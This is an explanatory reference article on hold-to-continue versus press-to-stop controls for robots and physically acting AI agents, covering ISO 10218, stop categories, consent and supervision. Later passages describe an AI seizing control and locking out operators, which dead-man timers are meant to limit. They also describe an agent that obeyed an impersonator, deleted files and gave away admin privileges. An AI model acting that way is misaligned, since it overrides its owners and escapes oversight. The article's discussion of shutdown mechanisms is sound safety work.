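# Hold-to-continue and press-to-stop controls for robots and AI agents that act in the physical world

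## How the two controls work and where robot standards require each

A hold-to-continue control lets a powered machine act only while a person keeps giving a signal. On many lawnmowers, for example, the engine cuts out when the user lets go of a bar on the handle. Under a press-to-stop control, the machine keeps acting until a person signals it to stop, as an escalator does until somebody presses the red button. Most industrial robots have both controls, and much of robot safety engineering consists of deciding when each applies. A designer may also rely mainly on automatic stops and limits built into the machine, with the person as a backup. These choices now also apply to AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose their own actions towards a goal, when they act through a robot arm or other physical equipment.

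In an imagined example, a robot arm washes a woman's back with a soapy sponge while she sits on a shower stool. She is both the person acted on, because the machine touches her, and the operator, because she holds or can press the control.

Suppose a robot arm is washing a woman seated on a stool, and she faints. With a hold-to-continue control, she has to keep a waterproof switch squeezed for the washing to continue, so when her hand goes slack, the signal ends and the arm stops. With a press-to-stop control, she starts the arm with one press and can stop it with a red button within her reach. The button stays unpressed when she faints, just as it would if she were content, so the arm keeps scrubbing her as she slides off the stool, until the program ends, a sensor trips or somebody comes in.

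A lapse is a period in which the person in charge is not attending, whether from fatigue, distraction, sleep or incapacity. Fainting is the kind of lapse that hold-to-continue handles best, but the control can still fail her. Her hand might stay closed, or she might slump with the switch wedged beneath her, and the arm would keep moving. If the arm does stop, it might pin her against the wall. A wet switch will also slip now and then when nothing is wrong, halting the wash. If these nuisance stops happen often enough, she will start looking for a way to keep the switch closed, such as a rubber band.

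### The controls and the stops

Industrial robotics has the most developed vocabulary for these controls. Its main international standard, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation around it. The table of contents of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists separate clauses for an emergency stop, a protective stop, a normal stop and an enabling function.

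A *hold-to-run control* starts a motion and continues it only while somebody holds the control. A car window without a one-touch function works this way. An *enabling device* is a held switch that permits motion but doesn't command it. The robot moves only if it also receives a motion command from a joystick, a second button or a program. Both are hold-to-continue controls in the broad sense.

In ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020), the two controls work together on a teach pendant, the hand-held unit from which a person programs and moves a robot. The enabling device permits motion while the operator holds it in a middle position, and it stops the robot if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, as someone might in a panic. To move the robot at full speed in manual mode, the operator must also hold a hold-to-run button. According to an older ABB manual, for the IRB 6400R, releasing the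 enabling device cuts drive power to the motors and applies the brakes. If the motors go off for another reason while the operator is still holding the device, the operator must let go before the robot can start again. ABB included that step to keep people from disabling the device.

An *emergency stop* is the familiar red press-to-stop button. A person presses it in an emergency, and it stays latched until someone resets it. A safeguard, such as a light curtain, floor scanner or door switch, triggers a *protective stop*, and work can resume once the condition clears. A *normal stop* is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the normal stop exists partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

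Letting go of an enabling device produces a protective stop, according to the list of safety functions that IBF Solutions reproduces from Part 2. So the two human controls usually produce different kinds of stop. After letting go, the operator can squeeze the device again and carry on. Pressing the red button is supposed to be rare, and the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms for work near people, warns against making it part of a daily routine. People stop a robot more readily when resuming is easy, for good reasons and bad.

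Stops also differ in what happens to the power that drives the motors. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into categories on that basis:

- **Category 0:** the power goes at once, and brakes and friction bring the arm to rest without any control over its path.
- **Category 1:** the motors first bring the arm to rest under control, and then the power goes.
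- **Category 2:** the motors bring the arm to rest under control, and the power stays on to hold it in position.

On Universal Robots' arms, the red button causes a category 1 stop, and an external safeguard such as a light curtain causes a category 2 stop. A fault or an exceeded safety limit causes a category 0 or 1 stop.

The stops are not numbered from best to worst. An arm without power depends on its brakes to hold it against gravity. Otto Görnemann, a machine-safety specialist at the sensor maker SICK, notes in KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* that a power failure combined with gravity can make the arm move unexpectedly and dangerously. An arm that keeps its power can back away from a trapped person on command, but it can also move when it should not, so it has to be monitored while it stands still. ISO (2020), in a draft of the current edition,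 called this function a monitored standstill. The same draft defined the safe state as the condition a machine must reach after a stop so that nobody is in danger, and added that some safe states last only while the equipment is being controlled. For the arm in the shower, standing still is probably the safe state, though that would be less clear if the arm were holding her up.

### Why a cut wire stops the machine

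A stop button can be wired like a doorbell, with a circuit that stays open until someone presses the button and current flows to signal the stop. If a wire in that circuit is cut, the fault doesn't show until someone presses the button.

A well-built emergency stop has contacts that stay closed until someone presses the button. While they are closed, a small current runs continuously from a safety relay, through the button and back, and the relay lets power through to the machine only while it receives that current. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, which stops the current, and the relay cuts power to the machine. A cut wire, a loose plug or a loss of power to the loop has the same effect. Several buttons can be wired in series in one loop, and pressing any of them breaks it. A radio link uses a heartbeat instead of a current. This is a message repeated at fixed intervals, and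 if several in a row go missing, the receiver stops the machine.

The loop itself can fail. If something crushes the cable so that its two wires touch, current can bypass the open contacts, and pressing the button won't stop the machine. A relay contact can also weld shut. Builders therefore run two loops and have the safety relay compare them. If they don't match, the relay stops the machine and blocks a restart.

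The emergency stop circuit is therefore a hold-to-continue control, since the machine runs only while a signal keeps arriving. For the human, it is still press-to-stop. The current shows that the wire is intact and the button is up, but not what state the person next to the button is in. If the woman in the shower faints, the current keeps flowing. An enabling device makes the signal depend on her grip as well as the wire.

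When a manufacturer describes a robot's stop as "fail-safe", the term usually covers equipment failures. Whether it also covers failures of the operator depends on which of the two controls the operator has.

### How a stop gets past the robot's software

A robot's movement commands normally pass through several stages. A planner, which may be an AI model, picks a motion. A motion controller converts it into joint positions many times a second, and the motor drives convert those into current. A bug, a crash or a bad decision at any stage can produce the wrong movement, and a stop command sent through the same stages could fail for the same reason.

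A safety-rated channel bypasses the robot's ordinary software. It runs from the button or enabling device to a safety relay or a small dedicated safety controller, and from there to the point where power reaches the motors. There it either opens contactors, which are heavy switches in the power supply, or blocks the signals a drive needs to turn electricity into torque, a function called safe torque off. Springs then close the brakes, which electric power had been holding open. The ordinary software may keep commanding motion, but its commands have no effect.

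The separation is most complete in a category 0 stop. In categories 1 and 2, the motors brake the arm, so the ordinary motion controller may still help slow it while the safety channel supervises. Universal Robots, for instance, gives its arms safety limits on stopping time and stopping distance. If the arm exceeds a safety limit, the safety system forces a category 1 or category 0 stop. Someone with access could also change the safety controller's settings. That is one reason the current edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a security assessment and, where a cyber threat could create a safety risk, protection against unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data.

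Standards grade these channels by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance level c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d allows fewer than one. In IBF Solutions' extract from Part 2, the default is level d for the enabling function and the protective stop, but only level c for the emergency stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment.

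The emergency stop gets a lower grade than the enabling device, probably because it is a backup for when other safeguards have already failed, whereas a technician standing beside the arm depends on the enabling device all the time. If so, the people who write robot standards put more weight on the enabling device when a person is within reach.

Designs that meet level d have usually had two channels. Universal Robots describes its design as two independent channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault can remove the protection. Staff at the control maker KEBA, interviewed in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) before the new edition came out, said the edition would also accept a design with a calculated rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. They wondered whether this would lead to single-channel safety systems. Emergency stops seem likely to stay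 physical, since the trade outlet The Robot Report lists hardwired buttons among the things that robots of every class will need.

### What ISO 10218 asks for in each mode

The third edition of Part 1 appeared in February 2025 and replaced the 2011 edition. The main changes listed in its foreword are new requirements on operating modes, design and cybersecurity, clearer requirements for functional safety (roughly, the reliability of the channels just described), and a division of robots into two classes, with a force test for the weaker class. The revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. Most of that text went into Part 2. ISO (2025) explains in Part 2's introduction that collaboration is a property of the whole application, not of the robot alone, so the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot".

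ISO 10218 does not cover care robots such as the arm in the shower. Its scope clause, printed in full in the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, household products, and the lifting or transporting of people. The standard assumes a workplace where the operators are working adults and the public is kept out. It is still the most detailed account of when a robot needs each control, but it applies to care robots only by analogy.

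In **manual mode**, a person controls the robot directly, usually to teach it a task, and often from inside the fence. According to Universal Robots' summary, the 2025 edition requires hold-to-continue in this mode, so the robot may move only while the operator keeps the enabling device active. KAN, describing the final drafts, adds that any portable unit that can start a motion, including a smartphone or tablet, must have both an enabling button and an emergency stop. A tablet that only displays data needs neither.

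The rule also keeps people outside the robot's space from starting the robot while someone is inside. For this reason, ABB tells anyone who enters the space to bring the enabling device along.

In **automatic mode**, the robot executes its program without anyone holding a control. Older ABB instructions on emergency stops forbid entering the safeguarded space in this mode and require anyone who needs to go in to select manual mode first. Today the safeguard may be a fence, a scanner that slows the robot when someone approaches, or a limit on force that makes contact tolerable. Universal Robots describes the 2025 rule as proper safeguarding according to the risk assessment. People have a press-to-stop control in this mode, but the safeguards are supposed to do most of the stopping before anyone reaches for the button.

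**Hand-guided control.** The operator leads the arm by hand. The 2025 edition has dedicated requirements for this, and they also specify hold-to-continue control. According to Universal Robots, a hold-to-run control must be close to the point where the tool attaches, and the safety system enforces a separate, configurable speed limit for hand-guiding. The designer may substitute a three-position enabling device if that eases the strain of holding a control for a long time.

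The standard calls for a hold-to-continue control when someone is within reach of a robot that could hurt them. A press-to-stop button is enough when distance or built-in limits keep the risk tolerable. A robot that runs its own program while touching someone, as the back-washing arm does, is harder to classify. It most closely resembles industrial automatic operation with a force limit, and the rules for automatic mode do not require a hold-to-continue control. Under those rules, the person being washed would have a press-to-stop button and would depend on the force limit.

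### What the 2025 edition changed for operators

Under the old edition, a manufacturer could leave the enabling device off an arm whose force was limited by design. Universal Robots did so and now has to change. It plans to ship only pendants with a three-position enabling device and to phase out the standard pendant by early 2027. The company interprets the new requirement as covering all robots. According to KAN's account of the drafts, the requirement applies only to Class II robots, which exceed any one of three limits: 10 kg of moving mass, 50 newtons of force or 250 mm per second. Class II includes the vast majority of industrial robots, so the disagreement affects few machines.

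The new edition also stops allowing manual and automatic operation to be mixed, and a safety-rated function handles the switch between the two modes. Only one source at a time may command the robot. While a person has direct control through the pendant, external interfaces cannot start a motion, and the person can always use the pendant to take control back from them. An AI agent that steers an arm through its programming interface would count as an external source, so whoever holds the pendant would have priority over the agent. After a stop, a safety-rated interlock must prevent an unintended restart. Universal Robots counts fifteen explicitly defined safety functions in the new edition, compared with four named ones in the old.

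Published accounts conflict over whether the revised standard still allows manual high speed, which lets an operator with an enabling device exceed the usual speed limit for manual work. Görnemann wrote that the revision no longer permits manual high-speed operation with protective devices partly switched off. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a blog post from the American standards institute, lists manual high speed among the modes that the new edition covers. The post deserves less weight because its description of the standard's scope matches the wording of earlier versions. Both could be right if ISO removed only the variant with safeguards partly switched off. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position*, a page of instructions for its software, the software offers the mode only on robots with a three-position enabling device and cancels the higher speed if the switch goes unused for five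 minutes.

These rules will reach factories slowly. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the legal requirements they cover. Universal Robots aims for certification by January 2027. Robots already in service keep their original certification, so arms without an enabling device will keep working beside people for years.

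### A simple comparison

The standards specify which control to use in each situation. The formula below weighs the benefits and drawbacks to show what the choice depends on more generally. The formula is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Divide the work into equal periods, such as one wash each. Let L be the chance of a lapse in a period, p the chance that a lapse releases the control, and f the chance of a nuisance stop. Let v be the value of the machine continuing while someone watches, c the value of its continuing unwatched, and s the value of its stopping. Compared with press-to-stop, a hold-to-continue control then changes the expected value of a period by

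**L·p·(s − c) − f·(v − s)**

The first term is the gain from lapses in which the operator releases the control, which happen with probability L·p. The machine then stops (worth s), whereas a press-to-stop machine would have carried on unwatched (worth c). The second term is the loss from stops when nothing was wrong, which happen with probability f. The period is then worth s instead of v. A lapse that doesn't release the control appears in neither term, because the machine carries on under either design.

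The first row of the table gives the result for L = 0.05, p = 0.8 and f = 0.1, when a successful wash scores one point (v = 1), a stopped wash scores zero (s = 0), and an arm working on an unconscious person scores minus ten (c = −10). Each of the other rows changes one value.

| Case | Gain: L·p·(s − c) | Loss: f·(v − s) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| p falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
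| s falls from 0 to −12 | −0.08 | 1.30 | −1.38 |

With the starting values, hold-to-continue is clearly better. Nuisance stops are twice as common as lapses, but an unwatched arm is much worse than an interrupted wash.

In the second row the control hardly ever releases when it should, perhaps because the operator has taped it down or dozes off with a hand still closed around it. Nuisance stops cause the same losses as before, and the control prevents almost no losses to offset them. With these numbers the break-even point is p = 0.2, so a held control prevents more loss than it causes if it catches more than one lapse in five.

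The third row describes a machine that is more dangerous stopped than running unwatched, such as an arm that supports somebody's weight. The gain turns slightly negative, but most of the overall loss comes from the other column, because every nuisance stop now does serious harm. For the same reason, hold-to-continue loses its advantage well before stopping becomes as bad as carrying on. With c still at −10 and the other values unchanged, this happens once s drops below about −2.1.

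The formula assumes that an alert operator can stop the machine equally well with either control, which ignores the time it takes to press a button or open a hand. It also uses the same L for both, although holding a switch might keep some people awake and tire others. Most of the evidence in the following sections concerns p (how often a failing operator lets go), f (how often a held control interrupts work unnecessarily) and s (how much harm a stop can do).

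## The case for hold-to-continue

The first argument for a held control is that the robot stops when the operator does nothing. A stop button works only if somebody is awake, notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button. With a held switch, the robot stops if a technician faints, drops the pendant or lets her hand go slack while she looks elsewhere, even if she does not know that anything is wrong. It also stops if the wireless link breaks.

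There is also a moral argument, which applies when the machine could hurt the person holding the switch. The machine then has her permission only while she keeps holding it. If somebody else holds the switch, the first argument can still apply even though this one doesn't.

### Stopping without deciding to

The first argument for hold-to-continue is that it should stop a robot sooner. In *Emergency stop switch and enabling switch*, Nobuhiro, Fukui and colleagues, engineers at the Japanese safety-switch maker IDEC, described what happens when a robot moves unexpectedly and frightens a technician. With an emergency stop, she has to realise that she must press the button, find it and move her hand there before the robot starts to brake. With an enabling device, the fright itself moves her hand. The engineers predicted that this would be far quicker, though they didn't time anyone. Collins (1989)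 timed part of the difference in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*. After people had let go of a held pad, they took another 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to reach and press the emergency stop.

People may also see the danger and still not press the stop button. Fukaya, Ikeda and colleagues (1993), in *Improvement of Operation Devices Suitable for Aged Workers*, collected complaints from workers and managers for Japan's government institute for industrial safety. They heard that workers often hesitate to press the emergency stop because dealing with trouble while the machine runs looks skilful, and stopping it may mean overtime or a missed shipment. Some older workers kept machines running because they weren't sure how to restart them. Letting go of a held switch is a smaller step, because squeezing it again resumes the work.

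### The three-position switch

The enabling device on a modern teach pendant is usually a spring-loaded switch with three positions. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* describes them like this:

1. **Released:** the contacts are open, and the robot cannot move under manual control.
2. **Pressed lightly:** the contacts close, and the robot may move. Letting go from here opens them again.
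3. **Squeezed hard:** the contacts open, and the robot stops.

Epson's *Enable Switch*, a page of instructions for the company's robots, labels the third position "panic". When a frightened technician relaxes her hand from that position, the switch passes through its middle position again. A simple mechanism would close the contacts there, and the robot would start moving. The contacts therefore stay open until she has fully released the switch, and she has to press it lightly again to continue. *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, by Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues, gives this reason for the design. IEC 60204-1 requires this behavior, and ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces the rule.

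Letting go of the switch can stop an arm without shutting it down. According to Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*, when the switch is released in manual mode, the company's arms stop but, unlike ABB's older IRB 6400R, stay powered on with their brakes released.

Much of the remaining design work concerns the springs. If the middle position takes too much force, a weak hand tires and lets go, and if the third takes too little, a strong hand squeezes into it by accident. Either way the robot stops for no reason, which raises f, the chance of a nuisance stop. The three grip switches that Kamatani and colleagues compared take about 3 to 12 newtons to hold in the middle position and about 27 to 46 newtons to push through to the stop. IDEC sells several versions because grip strength varies so much. In the Japanese figures the engineers used, men's grip averages about 17 kilograms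 stronger than women's.

### Do startled people let go or clench?

The third position exists because a startled person may clench her hand instead of opening it. On the older two-position switch, clenching keeps the robot running. Jeff Fryman, then director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, an American trade body, remarked in Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* (2002) that the old "dead-man switch" could get its operator killed.

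The claim appears throughout the trade, usually with little evidence. Fryman cited "studies and anecdotal information" but named no study. According to a note in ANSI/RIA R15.06, the 1999 American robot standard, tests have shown that people may release an object or hold on tighter, but the note doesn't identify the tests. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues at IDEC gave sources that are easier to trace. In *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, they based the claim on that note and on work at the Japanese government institute, probably an experiment that Fukaya and colleagues had described in 1993.

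Twenty-five people took part, sixteen of them aged 60 or over. Each stood in front of an industrial robot with a pendant in both hands and held down a green button to keep the robot working. After the participants had practised with the robot working normally, the researchers told them to carry on and to press the red emergency stop if the robot went out of control. A few seconds later, the researchers sent the arm towards the participant without warning. In the mildest version, the arm swept past half a metre in front of the participant's body. In the next, it rushed to within about 20 centimetres, and in the most frightening, it also knocked a piece of polystyrene foam at the participant.

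When people felt little danger, they kept pressing the green button. With more fear they let go of it, and with still more they hit the emergency stop. When they were most afraid, they pressed the green button harder, which was the worst reaction because that button moved the robot. The researchers hadn't expected this and attributed it to an inborn reflex that bends the thumb.

Fukaya and colleagues did not report how many people reacted in each way. That hardly matters for the design of the switch, because if some people clench, a switch that stops the robot on either clenching or release is better than one that stops it only on release. But it matters a good deal for p, the chance that a failing operator releases the control. Some participants kept pressing as before, in which case neither kind of switch stops the robot. Others pressed the emergency stop, as the researchers had told them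 to, so fright didn't always bypass deliberate action in the way IDEC's timeline suggests. The institute then built a prototype three-position switch, but the device it tested with older workers was a two-handed control. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people clench, but doesn't show whether they clench hard enough to reach the third position.

### Agreement that lasts as long as the touching

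The moral argument is easiest to see when a machine touches someone. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, applied the law of consent to human-robot interaction. Under that law, consent can make the punches in a boxing match lawful when they would otherwise be battery, and the person who gave it can revoke it at any time. They concluded that consent is often more than a condition to settle beforehand, because it defines the interaction with a robot for its whole duration. The woman in the shower agreed to a wash when she started the arm, but if she has had enough ten minutes later, that first press no longer shows what she wants.

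A press-to-stop robot arm washing someone carries on as if she still agreed until she objects. An example from Sarathy and colleagues shows what is wrong with that. A taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and she says nothing. The driver might have a legal defence, because he could reasonably believe that she agreed. But the researchers describe her consent as absent or, at best, reluctant, and they think the driver should notice and consider another route. Someone being washed by a robot could easily keep quiet in the same way, perhaps because she doesn't want to make a fuss.

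Affirmative consent is the principle that only a yes counts as agreement, so silence or a lack of resistance still counts as "no". Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021), in *Yes*, took the principle from feminist work on sexual assault and applied it to social media. They recount a criticism that the "No Means No" campaign, which Canadian students began in the 1990s, left women with the job of refusing, which is often hard to do. A stop button leaves a person being touched by a robot arm with the same job. A held switch gives the arm permission only while she keeps holding it, so she never has to refuse.

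Neither group of researchers proposed a held switch, and Im and colleagues wrote about people dealing with each other online. They require consent to be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. A held switch makes consent about as revertible as it can be, since she only has to open her hand to withdraw it, but it does not secure the other four. Her consent is not very specific, because holding the switch permits whatever the arm does next, and she can't use it to allow the arm to wash her back but not her neck. The switch also doesn't inform her of the next movement. She may be holding on only because a carer told her to, and holding anything for the length of a wash is a burden.

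Asking her more often would help with some of this, but Sarathy and colleagues thought it would be burdensome for a care robot to seek approval for every motor movement. Im and colleagues expected extraordinary costs if software enforced elaborate consent procedures everywhere. One of their suggestions is a periodic check, in which the system asks instead of assuming. The arm could wash only while she holds the switch, and also ask before it moves to another part of her body.

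Holding a switch closed is also only a sign of consent. In the law that Sarathy and colleagues describe, actual consent is the person's own willingness, and words or gestures are evidence of it. A switch wedged under her body gives no evidence that she is willing. The switch does handle an important case correctly, though. If she faints, she can no longer agree to anything, and the arm stops touching her because her hand opens.

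### When one robot passes the job to another

Consent is harder to keep current when one robot receives it and another acts on it. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse has a pharmacy robot deliver the medicine, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot give it to the patient. By then hours may have passed, and the bedside robot has no record of what the patient said or meant. Haklidir calls this gradual loss *consent chain degradation*.

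Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when a robot should ask again:

**Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A**

IR is how irreversible the action is, and A is how vague the original permission was. Δt is the time since the patient agreed, as a share of the longest time her consent can remain valid. D is the length of the chain, as a share of the longest chain allowed. All four run from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the robot needs fresh consent.

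In the worked example, giving the medicine has an irreversibility of 0.6. Three of a possible eight hours have passed, the chain has three of a possible five robots, and the vagueness is 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the other factors, Γ is 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead without asking.

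These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the same three robots gave the same medicine straight away, Γ would be 0.42, and nobody would ask the patient if the decision rested on the score alone. Haklidir also requires direct human consent for any action with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more. These actions include physical contact with a vulnerable person, so the rule would probably cover the back-washing arm if the woman were frail.

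Even if a robot gets fresh consent before an action, the person may want to withdraw it before the action ends. Haklidir acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet model withdrawal, since getting a halt signal through a chain of robots in time is an unsolved engineering problem. Frequent requests for consent would also teach people to approve them without thinking. Hold-to-continue could avoid the need for a halt signal. If every robot's permission lapsed unless a fresh signal kept arriving from the patient's switch, she could withdraw consent by releasing it, and a broken link would stop every robot beyond it. Connecting her switch directly to the robot that touches her would be simpler still.

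### Switches that stop AI systems by default

A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, applies the same default to AI systems in general. It proposes switches that cut an AI system's power, memory or outside connections unless a human regularly prevents this. In the simplest version, a mechanical timer cuts the electricity to a cluster of processors if nobody resets it. The author contrasts this with a tripwire, which acts only on a specific warning sign and so may never act. With a one-week timer, an AI that seized control and locked out its operators could in theory run for a week at most.

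This version of the argument from silence is much weaker than the one for a held switch. A robot with a held switch begins to stop as soon as the operator lets go, whereas a weekly timer would leave an AI agent in charge of a robot arm for days. If the arm worked near people, the interval would have to be a fraction of a second. Nobody can press a reset button that often, so the operator would have to hold something down, and the timer would be an enabling device again. The argument from consent doesn't apply if the person resetting the timer is an engineer at the AI company and the people at risk are elsewhere.

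The post's author accepts that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could bypass such a switch, and intends it for earlier systems. The author also grants that a badly made switch could create a false sense of security. One commenter objected that the switch works only while the model stays on hardware that has one. Another worried that a person who could withhold the reset could blackmail the AI.

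### One switch protects one person

The engineers who favour held switches accept that each one protects only its holder. Suppose two technicians are inside a robot's fence and one has the enabling device. If the arm swings at her, her startle reflex makes her hand stop it, but if it swings at her colleague, she has to notice and decide to let go, much as someone with a stop button has to notice and decide to press it.

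Under the American standard of 1999, as Miyauchi and colleagues quote it, only the person teaching the robot may normally be inside its guarded area. If others have to join her, she alone commands the motion, and each of them must carry and use an enabling device. IDEC makes separate grip switches for these extra people, and the robot can move only while everyone inside is holding a switch.

More switches mean more nuisance stops. If each of three people independently causes one in a tenth of working periods, about 27 per cent of periods will be interrupted. The equipment may not support three switches either. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*, the company's safety system supports a pendant and only one external enabling device, so a third person inside would have no supported switch to hold.

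Defenders of hold-to-continue don't treat the switch as enough, even for the person holding it. Nobuhiro and colleagues point out that letting go only withdraws permission to run, and they keep the emergency stop as the last resort. Only the emergency stop helps a visitor who walks in without a switch.

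## The case for press-to-stop

A stop button works for anybody who can reach it. People who favour press-to-stop also value the freedom it gives the operator, who can start the machine and do something else, or look after several machines at once. In their view, a robot that needs permission every second isn't worth much as an autonomous machine. They accept that the robot will keep running through a lapse in supervision, and rely on other safeguards to make that tolerable.

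### Free hands and several machines

A held switch takes up a hand. The woman in the shower may want one hand for the grab rail and the other for washing her face. If arthritis or a stroke has weakened her grip, she may not be able to hold the switch down, but she could hit a large button with her elbow.

A hold-to-continue switch also occupies one person per robot. Suppose a delivery robot needs human help for two minutes in every hour. One supervisor with a stop button for each robot could in principle look after thirty of them. With held switches, the same fleet would need thirty people, each holding a switch for the 58 minutes of every hour when the robot needs no help. Thirty is an upper limit, because two robots will sometimes need help at once and nobody can watch thirty screens closely. But even if one person could supervise only five robots, held switches would take five times as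 much labour.

How much this matters depends on c, the value of the machine continuing unwatched in the formula for comparing the two controls. It was −10 for an arm scrubbing an unconscious woman. For a robot mopping an empty corridor, an unwatched period is worth nearly as much as a watched one, say c = 0.9. With the other starting values unchanged, hold-to-continue now makes each period worse by 0.136. The formula's first term, which was supposed to be the gain, is now a small loss, because stopping the robot when its operator dozes off only leaves the floor dirty. Whenever continuing unwatched is worth more than stopping, hold-to-continue is worse than press-to-stop, even with a better switch that never causes a nuisance stop.

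The two sides disagree mainly about c. Defenders of press-to-stop think that fences, sensors and force limits can make unwatched operation nearly as good as watched operation. If they are wrong about a particular machine, running it unwatched saves labour but puts the people near it at greater risk.

### A stop for anyone nearby

Someone other than the operator is often the first to see a danger. KAN (2025), a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, points out in a paper on driverless farm machines that their danger zones are generally open to the public. A walker crossing a field has no enabling device, and a farmer could not give one to every walker.

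In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes what can go wrong when a stop depends on permission. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child. The child has no account and doesn't understand the system, and the oven has no mechanical stop. With a red button, the child could stop the oven without an account or an explanation. Requiring training creates a similar problem, since the trained person may be in another room or caught in the machine.

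Letting anyone press a stop button works when bystanders can recognize the danger without expertise and stopping is generally safe. Escalators meet these conditions, since anyone can see that a rider's clothing has caught. Even so, Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in the machinery strangled a rider. Under London's railway byelaws, anyone may press the button, but those who do so without good reason face a fine. Neither approach guarantees that a bystander will act, and in 2026 riders near Boston walked past a trapped man who later died.

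Letting anyone stop a machine is riskier when the stop works from a distance. Only people nearby can press a button on a wall, but an AI agent can receive a text message from anywhere. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A remote stop therefore has to check who is giving the order, which brings back the problem of the child and the oven. A robot that takes remote commands probably needs both a remote stop that checks identity and a stop on its body that anyone can press.

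### What ISO 13850 asks of the button

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), is the general standard for emergency stops. It requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as a means of releasing a trapped person. Once triggered, it stays latched until somebody resets it by hand. Start commands have no effect on the stopped equipment before then, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving.

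One clause, especially important to bystanders, requires the designer to arrange the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before deciding to press. A bystander only has to decide that something is wrong. An engineer decides in advance how hard the machine should brake, or whether it has to run through a shutdown sequence, and must make sure that the stop creates no additional hazard.

IDEC concludes that people should be able to find the button easily and press it without hesitation. The standard can require a red button, but it can't do much about the worries over lost time and restarting that Fukaya and colleagues recorded.

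ISO also forbids designers to use the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards, and classes it as a complementary protective measure. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, explains that the stop ranks below technical safeguards and changes to the machine's design because a person has to trigger it. This limits the standard's support for press-to-stop. The standard requires a button on almost every machine, but it doesn't allow a manufacturer to use the button as a reason to leave out the light curtain.

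### Approval and veto

Engineers who study supervision describe a similar choice in terms of decisions. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working at MIT on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The important boundary here lies between levels 5 and 6:

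- **Level 5:** the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the human approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer chooses an action and gives the human a limited time to veto it before going ahead.

If the human does nothing, the machine at level 5 does nothing either, but the machine at level 6 acts. Aviation researchers call the level 5 arrangement *management by consent* and the level 6 arrangement *management by exception*, and they have tested both on pilots. For example, if a flight computer works out a new route around a storm, an aircraft under management by consent keeps to the old route until the pilot accepts the new one. Under management by exception, it takes the new route unless the pilot refuses.

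Hold-to-continue resembles management by consent, and press-to-stop resembles management by exception, but only roughly. A pilot sees a route before approving it, whereas someone squeezing an enabling device approves whatever the arm does next. A stop button usually comes without a waiting period, so the person interrupts an action that has already begun. That is closer to level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the human. A designer could add a pause by having the arm announce that it is about to wash the woman's neck and then wait three seconds, so that she could use her button to veto the action before it began.

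The main argument for press-to-stop is that robots can make too many decisions for a person to approve one by one. A robot that makes ten decisions a minute would need 600 approvals an hour, and nobody could give each of them any thought. With press-to-stop, the supervisor can focus on the few decisions that look wrong, but she has to notice them. Perez's scale of autonomy for AI agents runs from tools that only propose actions for approval to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. He thinks the latter are the hardest to stop.

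A supervisor can also change the default partway through. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new procedure for its software agents, which run without approval until an AI monitor flags something dangerous and alerts the staff. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The agents ordinarily continue when the staff are in doubt, but after an alert the staff must stop them if they are still unsure. Half an hour would be far too long for a robot arm near a person, but the same arrangement could work with a much shorter limit.

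### Four kinds of interruption

A stop button is easiest to justify on an escalator. Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption and asks the same four questions about each: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough to justify stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

| Kind | Typical case | Who may stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | People may fail to press the button, or press it without cause |
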